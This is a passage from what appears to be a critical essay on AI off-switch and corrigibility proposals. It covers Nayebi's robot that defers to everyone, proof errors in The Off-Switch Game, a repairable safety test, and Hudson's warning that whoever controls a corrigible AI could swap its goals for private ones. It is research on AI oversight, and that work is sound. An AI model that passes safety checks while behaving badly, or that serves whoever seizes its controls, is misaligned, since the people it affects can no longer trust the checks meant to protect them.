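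Passing a check can also mean little. Nayebi's robot defers to an unreliable human because it is rewarded for deferring to everyone, including the toddler. That behaviour is robust but not necessarily good, and a proposal can do well on the second question by ignoring what made the question difficult.

Some mistakes in a proof are also more serious than others. Swapping the two cases of Equation 4 in *The Off-Switch Game* corrected the equation without affecting the main theorem. Tolerating a small rate of misbehaviour and sampling enough runs to detect any higher rate could repair Nayebi's safety test. The limit on the discount factor in the multi-round theorem is more serious, because removing it would take a different argument.

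The seven questions come from one case and mostly cover the ways that case went wrong. They leave out who controls the switch, so a proposal could pass all seven checks and still be dangerous if the wrong people control it. Hudson warns that a corrigible AI system would also let somebody replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may change it and how.
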